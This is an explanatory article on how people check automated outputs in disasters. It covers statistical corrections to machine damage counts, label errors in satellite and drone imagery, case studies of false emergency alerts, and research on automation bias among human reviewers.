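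The software's flags are useful here even though three in ten are wrong. If the reviewers had ignored them and checked 500 buildings chosen at random from the whole town, the margin of error would have been about 248. They would have needed around 1,265 checks to reduce it to 156.

A larger disaster doesn't require a larger sample to estimate the percentage of damaged buildings that were missed, but it does require one to estimate their total number with the same margin of error. Microsoft's map of the Venezuelan coast left about 60,600 visible buildings unflagged. If reviewers checked 300 of those and found damage in 2%, they would estimate that the map missed about 1,200 damaged buildings, plus or minus 960.

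### Prediction-powered inference

Machine-learning researchers have developed a more general version of this correction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from two unsatisfactory options. A scientist can treat a model's predictions as facts, which is cheap but may be biased, or can use only the small set of items that people have labelled, which is unbiased but imprecise. Their method uses the labelled items to measure the model's average error and then subtracts it:

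corrected average = average prediction over all items − average of (prediction − true label) over the labelled sample

They call the second part the rectifier. In the same town, a flagged building counts as 1 and an unflagged one as 0, so the average prediction is 0.10. This time the reviewers check 500 buildings chosen at random from the whole town. A typical sample would include 15 false positives and nine misses, so the average error would be (15 − 9) / 500 = 0.012. The corrected average would be 0.10 − 0.012 = 0.088, or 880 buildings.

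The 95% margin for the average is

1.96 × √( variance of the model's errors / *n* + variance of its predictions / *N* )

where *n* is the number of labelled items and *N* the number of unlabelled ones. When *N* is very large, the second part hardly matters. In the example it drops out, because the software has assessed every building in the town. The margin then depends on how much the model's errors vary and how many of them people have measured.

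Angelopoulos and colleagues note that, for simple averages, this method is already known in survey sampling as the "difference estimator". They extend it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities, with confidence intervals that are valid without any assumptions about how the model works. A disaster agency that buys damage predictions from a company could therefore correct the total without access to the company's model.

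If the model predicts poorly, the basic method can give a less precise estimate than the labelled sample alone. For a yes-or-no label, the method helps only if the model's mistakes are roughly speaking rarer than the thing being counted. Suppose 2% of buildings are damaged, as is often the case at the edge of a disaster zone, and the model is wrong about 5% of buildings, mostly because it marks intact ones as damaged. The corrected estimate would have a margin of error about 1.6 times as wide as the estimate from the labelled sample alone.

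*PPI++* (2023) deals with this by adding a setting, *λ*, that controls how much weight the predictions get. When *λ* is 0, the method ignores the predictions, and when it is 1, the method is the same as the original. The method calculates *λ* from the data, which gives 0.68 in the example.

| How reviewers use 500 checks | Estimate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, ignoring the software | 880 | ±248 |
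| Basic prediction-powered inference | 880 | ±192 |
| Prediction-powered inference with *λ* = 0.68 | 880 | ±172 |
| Separate samples of 200 flagged and 300 unflagged | 880 | ±156 |

The older method in the last row does best here because the reviewers chose how many buildings to check in each group. If they had sampled randomly from the whole town, they would expect only 50 flagged buildings. To estimate the number of damaged buildings, an agency needs only two random samples, one from each group, and basic arithmetic. The newer methods are more useful when the software gives each building a score from 0 to 100, or when the agency wants something other than a total.

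### What the sample has to represent

All of these corrections require the checked buildings to be like the unchecked ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume in the basic form of their method that both sets come from the same distribution, but they extend the method to some cases where the two differ in known ways.

A sample chosen for convenience can easily fail to represent the buildings being counted. Inspectors may visit houses near open roads when the worst damage is behind a landslide. A team may apply the error rate from last month's cyclone to a town with different roofs. On Microsoft's map of the Venezuelan coast, a sample of the visible buildings could correct the count for those buildings, but applying it to the 3,000 hidden by cloud would assume that damage was equally common there.

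Analysts often label buildings to train a damage model for a particular disaster. If they also use those buildings to measure the model's errors, it will look more accurate than it is, because it has already learned the answers for them. The correction will then probably be too small. Setting some labels aside for training and using the rest for checking avoids this problem, but it wastes labels when there are only a few hundred. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose training several models, each without a different part of the labels, and measuring each model's errors on the part left out of its training. They found that this gave more precise and more stable results than a single split.

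A separate sample for checking, which HASTE and the UN's DISHA tool can both supply, is simpler to explain and harder to get wrong.

### Checking only the doubtful cases

Reviewers with little time often check the items the software is least sure about. This is a good way to correct individual records, because those items are the most likely to be wrong. But their error rate is likely to be higher than the rate across all items, so it is a poor basis for correcting a total.

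Suppose the software's labels are low-confidence for 1,000 of the 10,000 buildings and high-confidence for the other 9,000. In the low-confidence group, it wrongly flagged 260 buildings and missed 60, so its count is 200 too high. In the high-confidence group, it wrongly flagged 40 and missed 120, so its count is 80 too low. The totals are still 300 false positives and 180 misses.

If reviewers check only the buildings the software is unsure about, they will find that it overcounts damage by 20 for every 100 buildings. Applying that correction to all 10,000 buildings in the town would subtract 2,000 from the software's count of 1,000, leaving an impossible minus 1,000 damaged buildings. Applying it only to the unsure group gives 800, which is plausible but still 80 too low because nobody checked the confident predictions.

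The solution is to check doubtful cases more often but not exclusively, and to give each checked case the right weight. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024), also by Zrnic and Candès, gives every item a known probability of selection, which is higher where the model is less certain. The analyst then divides each error found by that probability:

corrected total = sum of all predictions − sum over checked items of (prediction − true label) / probability of selection

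Suppose reviewers check one in four of the low-confidence buildings and one in 40 of the high-confidence ones, 475 in all. In a typical sample of low-confidence buildings, they find 65 false positives and 15 misses. Each of the 50 excess false positives represents four buildings, so the estimated overcount is 200. Among the high-confidence buildings, they find one false positive and three misses. Each of the two excess misses represents 40 buildings, so the estimated undercount is 80. The corrected total is 1,000 − 200 + 80 = 880.

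A checked sample can correct an automated count only if every building has a known, nonzero probability of being selected. If a reviewer browses the list and opens whatever looks odd, those probabilities are unknown, and weighting cannot correct the estimate afterwards.

Very small selection probabilities can also make the estimate unstable. If a building that the model confidently labels undamaged has a one-in-1,000 chance of selection and reviewers find it damaged, that single building adds 1,000 to the estimated total. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) found that when a model's uncertainty scores are poor, sampling based on them can produce noisy estimates and wide confidence intervals. It proposes moving part of the way back towards choosing every item with equal probability. Damage models trained on other disasters may well be confidently wrong about a new one,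 so an agency using them should choose a fairly large share of its sample with equal probability.

### When the reviewers are wrong

None of these calculations allows for mistakes by the reviewers. Suppose they judge the sample from a satellite image and recognise only 80% of the damaged buildings, without marking any intact ones as damaged. If their estimate is 880 damaged buildings, the true total is 880 / 0.80 = 1,100, outside the interval of 725 to 1,035. Quadrupling the sample would at least halve the interval's width, but it would still centre on 880.

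Reviewers who mistake intact buildings for damaged ones can also distort the total, even if they rarely do so, because the unflagged group is so large. If they make this mistake with 1% of intact buildings, they will report an average of about three damaged buildings in a sample of 300 that has none. Half of the six finds in the example could be such mistakes. A second person could re-examine all six in a few minutes, and each one found to be intact would lower the estimated total by 30.

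*Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) examined how often people misjudge damage from above by comparing labels for 15,814 buildings that both drones and satellites had photographed after Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey. People had graded the buildings in both sets of images on the Joint Damage Scale, which runs from "no damage" to "destroyed". Those labelling and reviewing the satellite images didn't see the drone images or labels.

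The satellite and drone labels disagreed for at least 29.02% of the buildings. Many buildings appeared in several satellite images, and the researchers got this minimum by choosing an image whose label matched the drone label whenever one existed. When they used the satellite image closest in date to the drone image, which is more like what an agency would have, the labels disagreed for 32%.

Most of the disagreement came from satellite labels showing less damage than drone labels. The paper's headline figure is that satellite labels under-report damage by at least 20.43%. This seems to refer to an excess of "no damage" labels, which the detailed results put at 20.8 to 21.9%, so it doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers missed a fifth of the damaged buildings. The gap was much wider for "major damage", where the paper gives a shortfall of 120 to 133%, which is possible only as a percentage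 of the smaller satellite count. On that reading, drones yielded 2.2 to 2.3 times as many "major damage" labels as satellites. For "destroyed", the totals from the two sources didn't differ significantly.

An agency correcting a satellite count could therefore have more confidence in a total for destroyed buildings than in one for all damaged buildings. A corrected total is most likely to be too low for minor damage. Among buildings with the drone label "minor damage", more had the satellite label "no damage" than "minor damage". All three disasters were hurricanes, though, and an earthquake that cracks walls but leaves roofs in place could produce a different pattern.

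To test whether the labellers were inconsistent, Manzini and colleagues compared satellite labels for the same building in different images and found that only 7.4% of pairs disagreed. This probably understates how much independent reviewers would differ, because the committee that finalised the labels had looked at all the satellite images of a building together, which would tend to make the labels agree. Even so, 7.4% is so far below 29% that the type of image must account for much of the disagreement.

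The study can't show which source was right, because the researchers didn't compare either set of labels with ground inspections. Drone images show far more detail, but the labels based on them can't be assumed correct. Floodwater can ruin the inside of a house without leaving any sign on the roof, and the labels from both kinds of image would then be wrong.

### One reviewer or several?

The same research group later measured how much review changes building labels. In *Looks Can be Deceiving*, Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2026) traced 74,128 labels through three stages: a first label, a check by one reviewer and a decision by a committee. Of the 187 people who supplied the first labels, 179 were high-school or middle-school students.

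| Source of image | Typical detail per pixel | Labels the committee changed after one reviewer had checked them |
|---|---|---|
| Drone | 3 cm | 6.85% |
| Crewed aircraft | 15 cm | 14.05% |
| Satellite | 30 cm | 20.86% |

After one person had labelled a satellite image and another had checked it, the committee still changed about one label in five. Some of these changes were presumably between "minor" and "major" damage, which wouldn't affect a count of damaged buildings. The committee could also be wrong, since it was looking at the same kind of image as the labeller and the checker.

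Manzini and colleagues recommend putting more review effort into the less detailed images and relying on group decisions rather than a single reviewer. This is practical for a sample of a few hundred buildings. A committee that takes a minute per building would need a little over eight hours for 500 buildings and about four working weeks for all 10,000. Here a small sample judged carefully is likely to give a more accurate total than a large one judged quickly.

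The agency can also send inspectors to a random selection of the buildings in the sample. Analysts can then apply the same correction again, treating the reviewers' labels as the predictions and the inspectors' findings as the truth. Matching the definitions is difficult because, according to Manzini and colleagues, the scales that people use for aerial images have no defined relationship to those that inspectors use on the ground. The agency would have to decide in advance what counts as "damaged" on both scales.

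### Condemned houses in Lake Charles

Remote assessments can also overstate damage. Hurricane Laura struck south-west Louisiana in August 2020, when the pandemic had stopped many home visits. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used drone images and "windshield" assessments, in which an inspector looks at a house from a passing car. The National Academies' *Compounding Disasters in Gulf Coast Communities 2020-2021* (2024) reports that too many houses in Lake Charles were labelled "substantially damaged", and that repairable homes were "slated for demolition" as a result. The study is based largely on meetings with local officials and aid groups.

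Manzini and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people mislabelled drone images and that repairable houses were demolished. But the study attributes the errors to a general lack of close-up inspection, without separating the drone images from the drive-by assessments, and it doesn't report that anyone demolished a repairable house. A city official said Lake Charles eventually had local engineers reassess homes to reverse the drive-by findings. The study gives no number of houses, so the scale of the problem is unknown.

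Even owners whose houses survived were harmed, because their damaged homes were exposed to the next storm while they waited for the reassessment. Hurricane Delta arrived that October. Owners who had to rebuild lost an exemption from newer flood rules and had to meet elevation requirements more than 50% higher.

In Alabama, property owners supplied photographs in place of an inspector's visit. FEMA's representative and some local participants gave the National Academies sharply different views on whether this had helped or hindered claims. Elsewhere in the region, local officials said they intended to end virtual inspections in future disasters.

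Correcting the total would not have helped these homeowners, because each demolition decision concerned one house. But a small random check could have warned the city early about problems with the whole list. If one in five of the condemned houses was repairable, engineers visiting 20 at random would have had almost a 99% chance of finding at least one repairable house. Finding several would have been reason enough to suspend the list and inspect every house on it.

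## What happens when a warning must go out before anyone can check it?

Engineers in Lake Charles could revisit a house long after a drive-by inspection, but an earthquake warning is useful only before the shaking arrives. Having a person check it first may use up all the warning time.

Suppose a reviewer needs 60 seconds to look at the evidence. The earthquake and flood times below are examples, and the missile time comes from the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018).

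| Warning | Useful time | Time left after a 60-second review |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 20 seconds | None: the warning comes 40 seconds after the shaking |
| Missile heading for Hawaii | 12 to 15 minutes | 11 to 14 minutes |
| River flood forecast a day ahead | 24 hours | 23 hours 59 minutes |

Even an hour's review would use only about 4% of the flood forecast's lead time. For earthquakes, people check beforehand, when they decide what evidence the software needs to issue a warning, and afterwards, when they decide whether to withdraw it.

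### What two seconds can buy

An earthquake sends out a fast, weak wave followed by a slower one that does most of the damage. Sensors pick up the first wave, and software estimates the earthquake's location and strength before the second arrives. According to AsiaOne's *When Japan's earthquake warning system cries wolf* (2026), Japan opened its system to the public in 2007, warnings go to phones, television stations and loudspeakers, and trains can take precautions.

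The first estimate of an earthquake's magnitude rests on very little data. On 24 August 2026, a laboratory in Chengdu, China, warned its users of a magnitude 7.7 earthquake five seconds after the ground moved. The national earthquake centre put the magnitude at 4.7. Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) reports that the laboratory's own estimate fell to 6.4 at six seconds and 3.7 at seven, and was 3.9 by the seventeenth. Waiting two more seconds to send the warning would have prevented the panic.

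Waiting to check a warning, though, means that some people get it too late. An automatic summary from ShakeAlert (2025), the US earthquake warning system, predicted that shaking would reach Carson City, 23 kilometres from the epicentre, about eight seconds before it reached South Lake Tahoe, 52 kilometres from the epicentre. The damaging wave was therefore expected to travel at roughly 3.6 kilometres a second. At that speed, a two-second wait would extend the area that gets no warning by up to 7 kilometres, and people there would be among those who feel the strongest shaking.

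Automatic release is easier to defend when the response causes little disruption. Crouching under a table for a minute is a minor interruption, but stopping a railway is more disruptive, and evacuating a city is far more disruptive still.

Japan had an error of the same size as the Chinese one in October 2026. The Japan Meteorological Agency's software placed a distant Russian earthquake much closer to Japan and estimated its magnitude at 9.9 instead of 6.9, which corresponds to about 32,000 times as much energy. The agency warned a wide area from northern to central Japan of possible shaking at level 7, the top of the national scale, but the strongest shaking recorded was level 1. Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026) reports that the agency withdrew the warning after eight minutes, but it had already affected trains in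 parts of the country. On 17 November the agency said it had repaired two malfunctions, according to News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*.

### Nevada: an earthquake that didn't happen

The Chinese and Japanese systems misjudged real earthquakes, but on the morning of 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, when there had been none. ShakeAlert's operations lead told KQED that this was the first completely false alert the system had delivered.

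FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* explains that the software requires data from at least four sensors, and this time it had five. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which runs ShakeAlert, later found problems with all five readings. According to its *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026), faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres corrupted the data from three stations. A fourth station had a broken seismometer, and a fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise.

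Three of the five stations had the same communications fault, so the software did not have five independent signals. If it had counted those three as one, it would have had three signals and, under the four-sensor rule, sent no warning. But a real earthquake might also first reach several stations that share a link, and this rule would then delay a genuine warning. USGS said in January 2026 that it was changing how the software recognises and processes false triggers while keeping detection extremely fast, though its account of the cause was still preliminary.

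Nobody could have checked the alert in time, because ShakeAlert's summary predicted that shaking would reach Carson City seven seconds after the first message and Reno after twelve. Once the message was out, staff on round-the-clock watch examined the data and judged the alert false. The first message went out at 8:07, and USGS had deleted the event from its website by 8:20, according to KFI AM 640's *USGS Shares False Report On 5.9-Magnitude Earthquake In US* (2025). USGS also announced the cancellation on X.

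An alert may look like a false alarm to the people who receive it even when the software worked as designed. In June 2026, people in Oakland and Berkeley received warnings of a real earthquake in Mendocino County but felt very little. ABC7 San Francisco's *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake* (2026) attributes the alerts to a delivery threshold set at "weak" shaking.

### Los Angeles: the right message in the wrong places

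On 9 January 2025, Los Angeles County meant to warn people near the Kenneth Fire, in and around Calabasas, Agoura Hills and West Hills. The warning went to nearly 10 million people. The fire was real and staff had drawn the correct area on the map, so better detection would not have prevented the mistake.

The message travelled through the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), the federal gateway that carries official alerts to phone and broadcast networks. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) states that the outline of the target area never reached the gateway's wireless channel. Genasys, the software company, blamed a network disruption. Its program didn't show staff that the outline was missing, and the alert went to the whole county by default.

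The explanation for the fault remains uncertain. In its reply to Congress, Los Angeles County (2025) wrote that Genasys had traced the fault to one version of the user interface but couldn't reproduce it. A Genasys representative told the Los Angeles Times (2025) that he didn't know whether the software was to blame. The county's after-action review then left the incident out. According to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*, the county responded that Garcia's report had already dealt with the incident, but that report had suggested that the county's reviewers investigate further.

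A second person would probably not have caught this error, because the map on the screen was correct and the county knows of nothing else there that looked wrong. Genasys has added a prompt that tells staff when an alert is about to go countywide, but it will help only if it checks the outgoing message rather than the map.

The wording made matters worse. According to KEYT, the message announced an evacuation warning "for your area" without naming the fire or any neighbourhood. If it had mentioned Calabasas, someone 50 kilometres away could have dismissed it.

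The county cancelled the alert in 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction about 20 minutes later. The correction began, "Disregard last EVACUATION WARNING", and only then explained that the warning was for the Kenneth Fire. A resident of Calabasas who stopped reading after the first sentence would have ignored a warning that applied to them.

Some phones kept receiving old alerts for days. The county attributed these alerts to phone equipment restarting after power cuts, while Garcia's report attributed them to overloaded networks, long alert durations and messages without unique identifiers. The county has since added the date and time to its message templates so that people can recognise an old alert, whatever the cause.

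### Hawaii: a drill that one officer believed

Hawaii's false missile alert of 13 January 2018 began when a supervisor at the state's emergency management agency ran an unannounced drill at the change of shift. The recording opened and closed with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the sentence "this is not a drill". One officer reported hearing that sentence but not the word "exercise". At 8:07 that officer chose the live template from a menu that also held the test templates, then clicked yes when the software displayed the prompt "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?"

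Hawai'i Free Press' *FCC* (2018) reproduces this account from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the networks that carry alerts. FCC investigators hadn't been able to interview the officer, so they couldn't fully judge whether the officer's belief was genuine. If it was, no confirmation prompt would have helped, because the officer was sure.

In Hawaii's false missile alert, the other officers had heard the word "exercise" and knew it was a drill. McGinnis (2018) concluded in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, her Senate testimony for the FCC, that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the alert. Hawaii had time for that check, since at least 12 minutes would have been available before a real missile arrived. The check had to happen before the alert went out, because phone companies and broadcasters had no discretion to question it.

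The agency knew about its mistake almost at once. By 8:10 it had told US Pacific Command that there was no missile, which the command already knew, and at 8:12 it cancelled the alert. (The agency's own timeline has 8:13.) It posted a notice on social media at 8:20. Staff didn't meet to discuss a correction over the alert systems until 8:27, and a real missile would have landed by about 8:22. At 8:30 they called the Federal Emergency Management Agency and settled the type of message in 45 seconds. An official started preparing the correction at 8:31, and it went out at 8:45.

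Within hours, the agency adopted a two-person rule for sending alerts and prepared a false-alarm message in advance, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Congress later gave the federal government primary authority to issue missile alerts, according to Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019).

### Cancelling an alert doesn't correct it

Hawaii took five minutes to cancel its alert and Los Angeles took less than three, but most recipients wouldn't have noticed. A cancellation stops equipment from sending the message, without removing it from phones that already have it or issuing an all-clear. For someone taking shelter, the useful measure is therefore the time until the correction arrives.

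| Warning | Where the error arose | Time to public correction |
|---|---|---|
| Japan earthquake, 2026 | Detection | 8 minutes |
| Nevada earthquake, 2025 | Detection | About 13 minutes at most |
| Los Angeles evacuation, 2025 | Delivery software | About 22 minutes |
| Hawaii missile, 2018 | Operator | 38 minutes over the alert systems |
| Ontario nuclear incident, 2020 | Operator | 108 minutes |

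The Ontario figure comes from Rozdilsky and Baldasaro, who describe a duty officer's false report of an incident at a nuclear plant. The earthquake agencies were fastest, possibly because their staff already watch the data and expect first estimates to be wrong, but five cases are too few to be confident about that. The Nevada time refers to a website rather than to phones.

In Hawaii, writing and sending the correction took 14 minutes, and a prepared text would have cut that to almost nothing. Staff spent part of the 15 minutes between the cancellation and the meeting phoning county agencies and broadcasters. The agency's checklist had no step for correcting a false alert, so staff had to work out during the crisis what to send. An officer with standing authority to send a prepared correction wouldn't have needed the meeting.

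The correction also has to reach the people who got the warning. The FCC recommended sending corrections through the same systems as the warnings. Hawaii's governor was slow to repeat the social media notice because he didn't know his Twitter password, and many residents would not have been looking at Twitter. Japan sent its cancellation as another earthquake alert. 김 (2026), in *열도 붕괴 수준" 日 '9.9 초대형 강진' 경보에 '혼비백산'…8분만에 취소*, quotes an online complaint asking the agency to make no sound when it cancels. A silent cancellation would be less stressful, but people hiding under desks might miss it.

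No one should withdraw a warning before checking the original signal against a source that doesn't share its fault, because withdrawing a true warning would be worse than leaving a false one in place for another minute. For a missile, that source is the military. For an earthquake, it can be stations that use a different communications link.

Some agencies still haven't applied these years-old lessons. On 29 November 2026, Washington State's emergency managers mistakenly set off tsunami sirens along the coast while assessing a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in Alaska that caused no tsunami. A county emergency official quoted in Focal News' *Washington Emergency Management Apologizes for False Tsunami Sirens* (2026) said her office found out when the public did, so it had nothing to tell the people calling 911. The Sequim Post's *False Tsunami Alarm Exposes Gap in Washington's Emergency Warning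 Procedures* (2026) reports that the state had no established procedure for telling residents that the sirens were an error.

### Do people ignore the next warning?

Many officials assume that false alarms make the public trust warnings less. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC, 2025) defines warning fatigue as the credibility an agency loses through false alarms. Its remedies include raising the threshold for warnings, being open about uncertainty and explaining what went wrong. Staff who receive thousands of outbreak alarms do stop reading them, but a member of the public may hear a tsunami siren only once in several years.

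Studies disagree on whether frequent false alarms make tornado warnings less effective. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States with a higher share of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29% more expected deaths. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern states and found that a county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether residents took protective action. People who believed false alarms were common were more likely to report taking it.

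The first study measured deaths, the outcome that matters most, but areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the analysis missed. The second relied on self-reports. Together they make it hard to believe that each false alarm simply uses up some trust, though they don't show that false alarms are harmless. Neither study covers a rare, spectacular error like Hawaii's.

A mother in Washington told Focal News that she got her children up a hill in six minutes and that it was "better safe than sorry". Her reaction is encouraging, but how people respond to the next siren will matter more.

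Fear of a false alarm can also discourage officials from sending warnings. ProPublica reports that emergency managers have lost their jobs after warning of disasters that fizzled, and that some hesitate to send alerts. It also describes how officials in Kerr County, Texas, failed to warn people adequately before the deadly flood of July 2025, though that doesn't prove that fear of being wrong was the reason. An agency that can correct a mistake within minutes has less reason to hesitate.

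### Alerts drafted by chatbots

Many emergency managers write warnings that are full of jargon or leave out facts the public needs, so they may be tempted to use a chatbot. After Hurricane Isaias reached the Gulf Coast in October 2026, a county emergency manager in Alabama used one to make a graphic of where high winds might strike. *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* (Bittle, 2026) reports that the graphic was wrong and that the manager had already published it when a meteorologist raised the problem with a disaster expert. Bittle adds that most emergency agencies forbid staff to use generative AI, but that experts believe many staff already use it.

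A ban on chatbots that staff quietly ignore may be worse than a rule that lets chatbots draft alerts with review, because a supervisor who doesn't know that a chatbot wrote the text has no particular reason to look for invented details. Authorised officials are still formally responsible, because only they can send alerts through IPAWS. After Hawaii, the FCC advised that more than one qualified person should approve the content of any alert to a large share of the population, and this advice applies equally to a chatbot's draft.

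We can't estimate an error rate from one bad graphic. A useful test would count wrong places, times and instructions separately from clumsy sentences, since a chatbot could easily improve the writing while getting the facts wrong. For urgent alerts, staff could draft templates with a chatbot's help months in advance, leaving experts time to correct them. During a fire or flood, an official would fill in the place, time and instruction, and a colleague would have only those three things to check.

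## Why do reviewers accept machine errors?

A reviewer who is given only a place, a time and an instruction to check can still approve a machine's error. They may not check carefully, or they may doubt the machine's output but defer to it. An agency needs to know which is happening, because a reminder to check carefully won't help a reviewer who already does.

### Following, missing and rejecting

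Automation bias covers two kinds of mistake. A reviewer who accepts the software's label of "destroyed" on an intact house makes what psychologists call an error of commission. A reviewer who overlooks a collapsed house because the software didn't flag it makes an error of omission.

People also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, when they reject correct output. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

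A study can make a poor reviewer look good if it counts only how often reviewers accept wrong outputs, or only how often they reject right ones. A reviewer can avoid the first mistake by rejecting everything, or the second by accepting everything.

Not every accepted error is a sign of bias. If an intact roof hides the damage and the software is usually right about such houses, it is reasonable for a reviewer to follow the software, even though it will sometimes be wrong. Accepting an error is automation bias only if there was contrary evidence the reviewer could have used.

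### Why agreeing is easy

Anchoring means giving too much weight to the first piece of information one sees. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) note in *Stuck on Suggestions* that even an irrelevant number can pull a later estimate towards it. So anchoring doesn't depend on trust, and an analyst who knows that a damage model is poor may still choose a grade closer to the model's than they would have chosen without seeing it.

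Reviewers can also check a system less carefully when it has been reliable for a long time. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose a system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 80% of its errors, so 2% of the final results are wrong. Developers then cut the system's error rate to 2%, but reviewers relax and catch only 40% of its errors. The share of final results that are wrong falls to 1.2%, but a manager who assumed reviewers still caught 80% would expect 0.4%.

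Psychologists have also found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is partly because people reasonably take into account how likely a target is. In the earlier example of a town after an earthquake, 70% of the flagged buildings were damaged but only 2% of the unflagged ones. Suppose a reviewer sees a dark patch on a roof, and such patches are 20 times as likely on damaged buildings as on intact ones, whether or not the building was flagged. The chance that the building is damaged is then about 98% if it was flagged and 29% if it was not.

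odds of damage = odds before looking × 20

- Flagged building: (0.70 / 0.30) × 20 ≈ 47 to 1, or a 98% chance of damage.
- Unflagged building: (0.02 / 0.98) × 20 ≈ 0.41 to 1, or a 29% chance.

A reviewer who marks a building as damaged whenever damage is more likely than not will accept the first patch and dismiss the second. This rule keeps total mistakes low, but the reviewer misses damage in the group where only a person could find it.

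Reviewers also accept machine errors because agreeing is less work. It usually takes one click, while disagreeing can mean working out the right answer, redrawing an outline or writing a justification.

### What happens when disagreeing takes extra work?

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI" (a scope is a category of emissions), which the worker marked correct or incorrect. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, without using an AI, and modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in the same kind of task.

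They varied three things at random, which gave eight groups:

- Half of the workers had to enter the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect. The others only had to mark it.
- Half saw three correct suggestions at the start, and the others saw three wrong ones.
- Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

The researchers scored only the last seven tables, which had four wrong suggestions and three correct ones.

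Workers who had to enter the right value marked fewer suggestions as wrong, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% versus 66%). After adjusting for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, Beck and colleagues still found fewer corrections but no difference in accuracy.

The article's abstract describes the extra work as reducing people's engagement, which sounds worse than these results. Accuracy rose by two points across seven tables, only three of which had correct suggestions. The share of correct suggestions that people wrongly rejected therefore fell by nearly five points, and by more if they also missed more errors. The workers seem to have needed more convincing before they would disagree with a suggestion, whether or not it was correct. That reluctance is harmful if it makes a reviewer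 miss an error about a flooded hospital, but it may help if reviewers keep changing correct labels to wrong ones.

Neither the first three suggestions nor the bonus made a clear difference. But three tables is a very short run, so this is weak evidence about someone who has seen a system be right for months. The bonus was also small, and most people had no realistic chance of winning it.

### Do sceptics make better reviewers?

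At least a week before the task, 1,230 of the workers answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more errors. They also rejected more correct suggestions, but they were more accurate overall, even after the same adjustments. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, but show the size of the effect only in charts. Workers who hadn't taken the survey performed much like those with favourable attitudes.

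More than half of the scored suggestions in the test were wrong. This favoured suspicious reviewers, so the result doesn't show that agencies should hire people who dislike AI. In a hypothetical comparison, a trusting reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs, while a sceptical reviewer catches 70% and wrongly rejects 15%.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Trusting reviewer's accuracy | Sceptical reviewer's accuracy |
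|---|---|---|
| 4 in 7 | 72.9% | 76.4% |
| 1 in 20 | 88.5% | 84.3% |

When the system is wrong only one time in 20, the trusting reviewer is more accurate overall. The sceptical reviewer still lets fewer machine errors through (1.5% of all outputs instead of 2%), so the better choice depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to spoil a correct result.

Workers probably accepted many of the errors because they didn't understand the reporting rules, and trust had little to do with it. They caught 82% of errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the rules to spot. One suggestion was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know two ways of accounting for purchased electricity, and only 21% of workers handled it correctly.

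Workers spent about 55 seconds on each table whether the suggestion was right or wrong, which gives no sign that they rushed past the errors. But Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of these mistakes people would have made on their own.

### Pathologists against the clock

Rosbach and colleagues first asked 28 pathology staff, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images without AI help. At least two weeks later, the participants judged the same images again with a real AI model's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

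An estimate of the share of tumour cells counted as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true share, because one kind of genetic test needs at least 25%. A case counted as automation bias if the person's estimate was correct without the model but wrong with it, and the model was wrong too. This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7%.

A model can make estimates more accurate on average and still cause harm near the point where a decision changes. Without the countdown, the typical estimate was 13.6 percentage points from the truth when people worked alone and 11.7 points away with the model. But of the 67 answers that crossed the 25% line to agree with the model, 38 changed from right to wrong and 29 from wrong to right.

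The 7% also understates how persuasive the model's mistakes were, because it is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the model was right and there was no error to accept.

Automation bias was equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 cases in 280 estimates each. The average error in those cases was 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe, but with only 19 cases in each condition and widely varying errors, the difference could easily be due to chance.

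Their evidence on anchoring is firmer, because it uses every estimate. They modelled the second answer as a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × model's estimate

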